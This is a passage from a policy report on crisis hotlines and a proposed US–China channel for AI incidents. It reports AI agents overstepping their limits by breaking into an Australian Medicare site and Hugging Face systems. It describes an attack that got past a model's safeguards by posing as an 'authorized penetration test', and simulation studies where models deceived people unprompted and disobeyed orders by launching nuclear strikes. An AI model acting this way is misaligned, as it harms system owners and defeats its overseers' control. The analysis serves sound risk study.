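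China does use hotlines when it sees a benefit. At least six connect Chinese and Indian officers along their disputed border, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that the 48-hour procedure does not apply to these hotlines. The officers discuss small local incidents that both sides may want to contain, without having to speak for their governments about who owns the land.

### The Korean lines

North and South Korea opened their first telephone line in 1971. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) calls the network they later built a good example of how hotlines can reduce risk. North Korea has repeatedly cut these lines to show displeasure. It cut them in February 2016 after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and restored them in January 2018. It cut them again in June 2020 over leaflets activists had sent across the border. After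 the lines reopened in July 2021, North Korea stopped answering within two weeks, when the United States and South Korea began military exercises. It resumed answering that October and stopped again in April 2023.

North and South Korean officials normally call each other every day, so silence is easy to notice. North Korea can also protest by not answering, at little risk to itself, at least until a real accident happens. But an unanswered message may still have been received. In July 2025 South Korea sent six stranded North Koreans home by boat. South Korean officials said the North had not replied to notices passed on by the United Nations Command, yet North Korean vessels were waiting at the handover point.

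### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The generals in charge of military operations in India and Pakistan have had a hotline since 1971 and normally use it every week. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir.

India's director of operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart soon afterwards. He said the Pakistani side turned him away and told him to expect a severe response. Pakistani leaders could hear India's claim that it wanted no wider war, but to accept it they would have had to leave the strikes unanswered.

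By 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. India's foreign ministry said that at 12:37 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's embassy asked for a call between the generals, but that technical trouble kept Pakistan from connecting to the hotline. The generals spoke at 15:35 and agreed to stop all firing at 17:00. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held, and the generals spoke again on 12 May.

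President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Vice President J. D. Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been talking to Indian and Pakistani leaders for two days. Pakistan thanked Trump, whereas India insisted that the generals had settled the matter directly. Both accounts serve a political purpose, because Pakistan wants outsiders involved in the Kashmir dispute and India does not. The fighting probably made both governments more willing to stop, since each could now claim a success and had seen that its air bases were vulnerable.

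The hotline therefore probably did not create the will to stop. But two armies that want to stop still need to agree on a time and hear it from officers who can give the orders, and the generals' line was well suited to this. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it reportedly did not use the hotline, and it publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The two countries' agreement on giving notice of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

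### Where the messages failed

The table sorts some of these cases by the four conditions that a message has to meet.

| Message | Sent? | Arrived in time? | Believed? | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson on the carrier aircraft, June 1967 | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Possibly; Kosygin informed Egypt |
| Brezhnev on acting alone, October 1973 | Yes, through Dobrynin | Yes | Yes, perhaps too much | Yes; it led to the American alert |
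| Norway's rocket notice, 1995 | Yes | Not to the radar crews | – | No |
| Milley's assurance, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Unknown |
| Austin's call, February 2023 | No; Wei refused it | – | – | No |
| Ghai's explanation, 7 May 2025 | Attempted | After the strikes | No sign of it | No |
| Pakistan's request to stop, 10 May 2025 | Yes | After a delay | Enough to act on | Yes, with American pressure |

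The failures since 1963 often happened because a government chose not to talk or received a message that did not change what it wanted, and rarely because messages travelled slowly between capitals. Messages helped most when they explained a military movement that could look like an attack, or when both sides had already decided to stop.

### What researchers know about the effect of hotlines

No study isolates the effect of hotlines on the risk of war. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a review for philanthropists, finds a clear case for how hotlines could help but little empirical evidence that they do. According to Lawfare, evidence is scarce because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without the hotline. Simon and Simon found only four articles that analysed the Washington–Moscow line in any depth, and thought all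 four had serious weaknesses.

Comparing the years before and after a hotline opened would be misleading. Rivals tend to build one just after a frightening crisis, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 and Washington and Beijing did after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. The next few years would probably be calmer even if nobody used the line. To isolate a hotline's effect, researchers would need changes unrelated to politics, like the scheduled rotation of ambassadors. Accidental breakdowns could serve this purpose, as when a farmer in Finland ploughed through the Moscow cable in 1965, but they have been too rare to compare crises with and without a working line.

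The number of hotlines is poor evidence that they work. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have come to value them more for prestige than for their use in a crisis. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, find that the institutions behind nuclear hotlines have competing ideas of what "communication" means. For example, an American official may judge a hotline by how fast the other side answers, while a Chinese official may value the talks that set it up.

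### Deception and false confidence

Governments can use a hotline to deceive each other. Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967 may have been a delaying tactic, and a government could use the line to calm a rival just before attacking it. Officials may also deny what their government is doing. In February 2018, fighters allied with the Syrian government, including Russian mercenaries, approached an American position in eastern Syria. American officers asked the Russian command about them over their military line. The Russians said the force was not theirs, and American aircraft killed many of the attackers.

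Closing a hotline would not stop officials from lying, because they can also lie through embassies and newspapers, as Soviet officials did before the Cuban missile crisis. The particular danger of a hotline is that leaders may act on a message before anyone can check it. They can reduce this danger by treating the message as a claim to test against satellite and radar data. Asking Russia about the force in Syria was useful even though the answer was misleading, because American commanders learned that Russia would not openly defend it. They could then strike the force with less fear of a wider war.

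Another objection, raised in the Chinese comparison with seatbelts, is that a hotline could make leaders careless. Suppose one country flies 50 patrols a year near another's coast, and each has a 2% chance of an accident, for an average of one accident a year. If one accident in ten leads to fighting, a hotline that halves that risk cuts the expected number of fights from 0.10 a year to 0.05. But if the hotline makes the first country confident enough to double its patrols, the number returns to 0.10, and the other country faces twice as many patrols with no less danger than before.

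Whether a hotline leads to more patrols depends on why the patrols take place. A navy that already flies as often as its budget allows will not fly more because of a telephone line. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts fear this effect, but gives no figures showing that American patrols increased after the lines opened. China's record of not answering also gives American commanders little reason to count on a call. The objection is stronger against a hotline that works well, and two rivals could address it by agreeing to limit patrols as well as to set up the line.

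## How AI development can produce misread intentions

When a missile goes astray, the government that fired it usually finds out quickly and can explain what happened. But a government may know nothing about a stray *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. A private company may be running the agent without having noticed that the agent has broken into a foreign computer. AI development could also lead to conflict because governments cannot see how capable each other's AI systems are, because automated forces may react before leaders can talk, and because a state that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless may attack first.

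### Attacks that nobody ordered

An AI agent that exceeded its instructions could start a war only if several other things happened. It would have to enter a system that matters to another state. That state would then have to notice the intrusion, fail to identify the culprit, blame a rival government and retaliate before anyone corrected the mistake.

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not know which model powered them and could not tell the public whose they were. It reported the attack to the police and blamed no state. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intrusion had happened during a test of its own models.

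On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got into the Medicare site, where it read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. If Australian analysts had found these traces in June, they could reasonably have suspected that a foreign intelligence service was exploring the network.

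OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the notification to a mailbox where the public can report security problems, and the agency responsible for Medicare did not look at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch had similarly stalled inside the Russian government.

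Neither incident caused an interstate crisis. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that Australia opened an investigation. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The Australian government learned who was responsible from the same email that revealed the breach, so it never had to guess. The two incidents are good evidence that agents exceed their instructions and that explanations can come late, but in neither did a government blame the wrong state.

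A government is more likely to make that mistake if it already expects an attack. Suppose it finds traces of an intrusion that a stray agent would be three times as likely to leave as a rival's hackers would. In calm times, the government might assume that its rival is behind 20% of unexplained intrusions, and the traces should lower its estimate for this one to about 8%. In a crisis it might start from 80%, and after seeing the same traces it would still be about 57% sure that its rival was responsible.

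Deliberate attacks using AI agents make accidental ones harder to recognise. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in early July in which up to eight agents worked for four days. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the work as an "authorized penetration test". The Israeli security firm Dream analysed the attack but could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan confirmed the intrusion but did not name a source.

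In such cases, perhaps no one will come forward as OpenAI did. Lee writes that the developers of Chinese models do not report criminal uses of them. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer may have no record of what the model did.

A state that ordered an attack could also blame an AI agent that acted without orders, and once other states expect this, they will doubt even governments that truthfully report an accident. Three American agencies issued voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026 that defines "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its limits without direction from its operator or an adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece on the guidance, calls for a standard record of each incident, including the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed and the effects.

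A government that shared such a record would give a rival something to check, which is more convincing than a denial. But the government could forge the record, so the rival would have more reason to believe an independent investigator. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what its models had done.

### What governments cannot see

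Satellite images can help analysts estimate a data centre's size, but they cannot show what the AI models inside can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous this is. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals have built. Outsiders can count missiles from above, but they cannot easily assess the datasets, private code and computing clusters where progress in AI lies.

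A government that overestimates a rival's AI may rush to arm or attack out of fear, and one that underestimates it may demand too much. Both mistakes come from uncertainty about strength, the kind of uncertainty that Fey and Ramsay found makes disputes harder to settle peacefully.

Private companies make a government's intentions harder to read because they do much of the most advanced work and set their own timetables. When an American company suddenly expands a data centre, Chinese officials may wonder whether the US government asked it to, and American officials may be unable to explain the expansion. If Australia had noticed the Medicare breach in June and asked American officials about it, those officials could have denied American involvement in good faith and been wrong, because OpenAI itself did not discover the breach until August.

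Kreps thinks fast development could be safer than slow development if governments can watch it happen. Published test results, hardware audits and measurements of energy use would let them follow a rival's progress without seeing its code. She also hopes AGI could help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction. She assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the period of uncertainty she describes is long.

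She acknowledges that a state may end up at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Miles Brundage, another contributor, objects instead that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. He says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do, and that a faster race would produce more accidents for governments to misread.

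Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, doubt that ordinary arms control can supply the missing information. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Such standards would help a government tell a weapon from a commercial product, but would reveal less about how good the weapon is.

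Openness can also make war more likely even as it removes uncertainty, because a government that learns its rival is only months from a decisive advantage has a new reason to attack.

### Responses faster than messages

Automated systems could turn a small incident into a large one before leaders have spoken. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the sequence Washington and Beijing want to avoid. An automated weapon or cyber system responds to a provocation with no human involved, a system on the other side responds to that, and the exchange grows into full conflict before people can intervene.

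On the last day of the Six-Day War, Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about one hotline message every half hour. If two automated systems took turns and each answered within a minute, they could make 30 moves between messages. A faster hotline would shorten the gap, but leaders would still need time to find out what had happened and decide what to say.

Militaries may accept this danger because they worry that if they wait for human approval, they will lose to an adversary that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

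In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from their talks included the agreement. Its value would depend on what counts as taking part, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a recommendation has little chance to question it. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI.

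Many automated responses, such as disconnecting an infected computer or blocking an attacker's traffic, do no damage abroad. The danger comes mainly from automated counterattacks. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the European Union to monitor autonomous agents in real time and invest in AI defences, neither of which requires striking back. A government can let its systems block intrusions automatically and still require a person to approve any retaliation, which leaves time to contact the other state first.

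AI can also speed up the investigation that should come before retaliation. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion into its systems, and finished in hours instead of days. The first models it tried refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. But even a detailed record of what an attacker did may not show who sent it, and Hugging Face could not say in its notice which model was behind the intrusion.

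### Language models in simulated crises

Several experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises one in which the models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

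A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, found similar results. Models sometimes used deception without being asked to, or disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce these risks. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the findings may not apply to those militaries would use now.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which models faced each other in simulated nuclear crises. Claude handled escalation much as a sophisticated human leader would, while GPT's decisions showed wishful thinking of a kind common in people. Gemini's decisions resembled the scheming of some real leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests models on escalation, as well as on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

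These experiments cannot show how likely a real government with AI advisers is to go to war, because a simulated state has no citizens to lose and a model's choices may depend heavily on how the experimenters describe the crisis. They are more useful as a warning about misread intentions. *AI Arms and Influence* predicts that AI will take a growing part in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in crises, even if leaders keep control of nuclear launches. If a model drafts a threat, a rival may take the wording as evidence of the president's resolve when the wording mostly reflects that model's tendencies.

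A government may not know what its own AI system would do in a crisis, so it cannot tell a rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* imagines two states that sign an arms control agreement and then let their AI models guide their decisions. It argues that nobody could enforce the agreement, because no current method can verify that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically.

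### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state may also attack because it correctly understands where its rival is heading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one country lasting dominance over the rest. It might, for example, find every hidden missile submarine or produce a near-perfect missile defence. Competition raises the risk of a preventive attack because it encourages both sides to hurry towards such a breakthrough, which leaves the state that is behind less time to find an alternative to attacking.

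Whether an attack makes sense for the state behind in AI depends heavily on whether the state ahead could escape nuclear retaliation. Suppose two equal nuclear powers are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, this year and for the next ten. If they fought this year, each would lose 3 and have an even chance of winning the prize for all 11 years. The state behind in AI therefore expects 0.5 × 11 − 3 = 2.5 from attacking now. Next year, AI will raise its rival's chance of winning to 95%.

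| | If the leader still fears retaliation | If AI protects the leader from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| What a war next year would cost the leader | 3 | 0.1 |
| What the leader would expect from that war | 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.4 |
| Most it would concede over the ten years | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Most the other state could get from peace, including all of this year's prize | 4.5 | 1.6 |

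If the leading state still fears retaliation, the two states can find a deal that gives the lagging state more than the 2.5 it expects from war. If AI removes that fear, they cannot find one, and the lagging state attacks. This is the commitment problem behind other preventive wars. A hotline would not solve it, because nobody could hold the leading state to a promise to share the prize.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model this example follows, also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that AGI would free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, a country with an AI lead might become much richer and stronger and still be unable to invade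 a nuclear power safely.

But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume. In the example, the state that is behind would attack if it thought the chance of losing its deterrent was above about 69%, even if the real chance was zero. Sharing evidence that the rival's AI cannot find submarines might prevent a war, but the rival would have to reveal what its AI can do, and it would gain little by revealing a weakness. The problem is partly one of private information, although sharing that information would not help a state whose fear was justified.

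In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that the absolute probability of preventive war is low. They think such a war is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that came close to achieving it. They call the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival has reason to intervene because the leading state could either lose control of its superintelligence or keep control and use it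 to dominate, so any state that tries to build one should expect sabotage.

Their escalating measures begin with spying. A state might then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building or threaten other targets. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary because large data centres are hard to protect from lesser attacks. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

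The proposal addresses the commitment problem directly by using a threat to keep the leading country from gaining the power that would tempt it to break a promise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this is an advantage, because mutual deterrence would slow both countries down and prevent a race.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage works only if each side can see enough of the other's projects to know when to act and can sabotage them. A government that cannot see inside a data centre might sabotage an ordinary commercial service, or wait too long to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspectors could distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones, perhaps helped by AI that reports only whether a facility is complying, though they describe such AI inspectors as still speculative.

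Secret sabotage is also an unreliable way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. Yet they recommend attacks that leave few traces, and note that the unpredictability of AI training would help to hide them. If a state mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault, the attack may delay its project but will not warn it to stop. A state that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault or for an intrusion by a stray agent.

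Escalation is another concern. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea, but these precedents are not very reassuring. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so that case provides little evidence about whether sabotage starts wars. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Israel and the United States eventually bombed Iran.

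*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a similar strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. In the example, protecting its nuclear deterrent raises the most it could get under peace from 1.6 to 4.5. It can build much of this protection alone, without trusting anyone's promise, though a rival might mistake some of the new defences for preparations to attack.

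### Reasons for doubt

Liao told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. But he expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly before a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider, and he wants researchers to "do this homework before paying a terrible price."

A more practical reason for doubt is that, according to *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), experts think established security measures and policies can largely control the threat from agents. The Medicare breach fits this view, because the agent exploited a weakness in the website that its owners could have fixed. Better security would reduce intrusions, but it would not show a government who was behind the ones that still succeeded.

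Governments also tolerate a lot of hacking. Taiwan's security service counted 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day in 2025, and Lee heard officials and executives there discuss a similar figure without alarm. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains from a hacking group that had worked for Chinese state clients and targeted NASA and the Senate. Xi visited the White House a month later. If governments respond this mildly to hacking they have traced to a rival state, a single intrusion by a stray agent seems unlikely to start a war in peacetime.

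The danger is greater if the agent enters a missile-warning network while two states are already close to fighting. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert, argues that the Australian breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without a political decision. A government that found an agent in its warning network might have only minutes to decide whether a rival had sent it, whereas OpenAI took almost two months to discover what its agent had done in Australia.

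## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a standing channel through which either could tell the other that an AI intrusion was an accident. Each government described the channel in a single sentence. As of early December, neither appears to have published a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or any rules for using the channel.

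### Talks before the channel

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

When the two presidents met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement covers only the final decision, so either military could still let AI interpret the radar data that a president would rely on to make it.

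By then researchers had proposed several *confidence-building measures* for AI, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what they build. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that other forces could recognise them, and keeping such vehicles out of some areas. In 2023 a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, produced a list of measures for large AI models, including crisis hotlines and sharing incident reports.

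The 2021 proposals mostly concern machines that belong to armed forces. A navy knows which ships it owns, but a government may have to explain the behaviour of a private company's AI agent that it had never heard of.

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, as reported in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The officials who negotiate tariffs also run the new dialogue, whereas diplomats and security officials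 ran the Geneva talks.

### What the two governments wrote

Xi's visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late that night, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own account on Saturday. The table compares the passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full.

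| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

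The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account of the dialogue and the channel does not use the term. The difference in wording probably matters little in practice, because the Trump administration applies the term to AI in general. But if an American official took it literally, a break-in by an ordinary AI agent might not count as an SI incident.

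Both texts leave out the same details about how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out the next morning that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what notice each side would give. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

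Reports differ on whether the channel exists yet. Bessent discussed it in a speech in New York on 10 November. Etnet, a Hong Kong news service, reported in *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026) that the two sides had already set up a mechanism for direct contact about serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported only that they had agreed to establish one. The second version is closer to the September texts. It also fits *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in which The Straits Times expected the leaders to try to bring the idea closer to completion at their November meeting.

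### What officials have only said

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced their agreement on military AI in a CNBC interview the next day. The agreement does not appear in any written statement.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would allow much more, because AI could choose each target once an officer had approved the operation.

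The Chinese account is less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim but do not commit China's armed forces to anything.

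TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a written rule would be hard to verify, because a satellite cannot show whether a person or a computer approved a missile launch. But military lawyers and commanders could turn a published text into orders, and each government could hold the other to the same wording.

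Trump's remarks are hard to read as a commitment. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that on 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and quotes him as telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump did not say what the guardrails were. He may have meant that he would accept an agreement with China but not an international regulator.

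### One accident, step by step

A hypothetical accident shows which rules the channel would need. An American AI company asks an agent to collect shipping data. The agent breaks into a Chinese port's network and changes a setting, which stops several cranes for an hour.

A government cannot report an incident until the company whose agent caused it notices. OpenAI took almost two months to discover its agent's intrusion in Australia. The two governments have not agreed on how closely companies must watch their agents or how long they must keep records of what the agents did.

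An AI company that discovers an intrusion has to tell its government before the two governments can discuss it, but it may prefer to fix the problem quietly because a report could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives large developers 15 days to report most of the incidents it covers to a state office. That is far too slow if Chinese investigators are already deciding whom to blame. Governments still need a rule that requires companies to report cross-border incidents to a named national office within hours.

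**The government has to decide whether the incident qualifies for the channel.** Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The port intrusion meets Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's, since the cranes stopped for only an hour.

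Triolo's test could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them carefully. Chan's test would exclude an agent that quietly looked around a defence ministry's network without damaging anything, even though this kind of incident most needs explaining because it looks like spying. The two governments could use both tests, calling each other immediately about incidents that cause harm or involve sensitive systems and sending a weekly list of the rest.

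Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that ordered an attack has no reason to report it. It could still help with attacks by criminals, whom both governments may want to stop.

**The government decides whether to send the notice.** Suppose the American government would lose 2 units by admitting the accident, through embarrassment and what the notice would reveal about the company's technology. If it stays silent and China blames it for an attack, it loses 20. It does better by staying silent if it thinks the chance of being blamed is below 10%. A voluntary channel would therefore mostly report accidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway.

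A duty to report would help, but it would also make silence evidence that an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose that of 100 unexplained intrusions from the United States, 50 are accidents and 50 are deliberate. American officials report 40 of the accidents within a day and never pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. If a day passes without a notice, the intrusion is one of the 10 unreported accidents or the 50 deliberate intrusions, so China should raise its estimate that it was deliberate from 50% to about 83%.

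In the port case, Chinese officials would be in this position on Tuesday, the day before the company discovered what its agent had done. When an accident goes unreported because nobody at the company has noticed it, a government's good record of prompt reporting makes the accident look worse. Rules on reporting accidents therefore need to come with rules on detecting them.

**The notice has to reach someone who can act on it.** At 5 p.m. on Wednesday in Washington, it is 6 a.m. on Thursday in Beijing in winter. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has publicly named an office that would answer at that hour. Triolo thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Those staff would need a contact at the port authority, because a notice that stayed in a finance ministry would fail as Norway's rocket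 notice did in 1995.

Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two governments would need to decide in advance which systems qualify and who may alert a president at any hour. They might also have to choose between the AI channel and a military line. The September summit produced a separate agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the agent had entered a Chinese naval network, American officials might not know which to use, and China has often left military calls unanswered.

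**The other government has to be able to check the account it is given.** According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A useful notice about the port would include the times when the agent entered and left, the addresses it connected from, the files it touched and its original instructions. Chinese engineers could compare most of this with the port's own records. A match would show that the Americans knew what the agent had done, but would not prove that nobody had ordered it to do so.

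The notice would reveal what the company's model can do, and the Chinese reply would reveal how much the port can detect. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The governments have not said what a notice must contain, or whether the recipient may publish it or use it as grounds for sanctions. If the recipient may do either, the sender has a strong reason to leave things out.

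**The other side has to respond.** At a minimum, someone in Beijing could confirm that the notice had arrived. A stronger rule would require both governments to delay retaliation for a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, while their engineers compared records. A government might refuse because a rival could use the delay to complete a real attack, although the government could still block the agent during that time.

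The port might also notice the stopped cranes on Monday, before any American knew of the accident, and Chinese officials might then want to ask Washington about them. EconoTimes reports that Bessent described each side promptly warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A right to ask questions would be at least as useful, because the victim may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did. An American official who received such a question could ask the main companies to search their records for the port's address.

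The channel would work less well for models that anyone can download. If someone in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might know no more than Washington about who was responsible. The two governments would need to decide whether a model counts as a country's own because a company there built it, because someone is running it there, or both.

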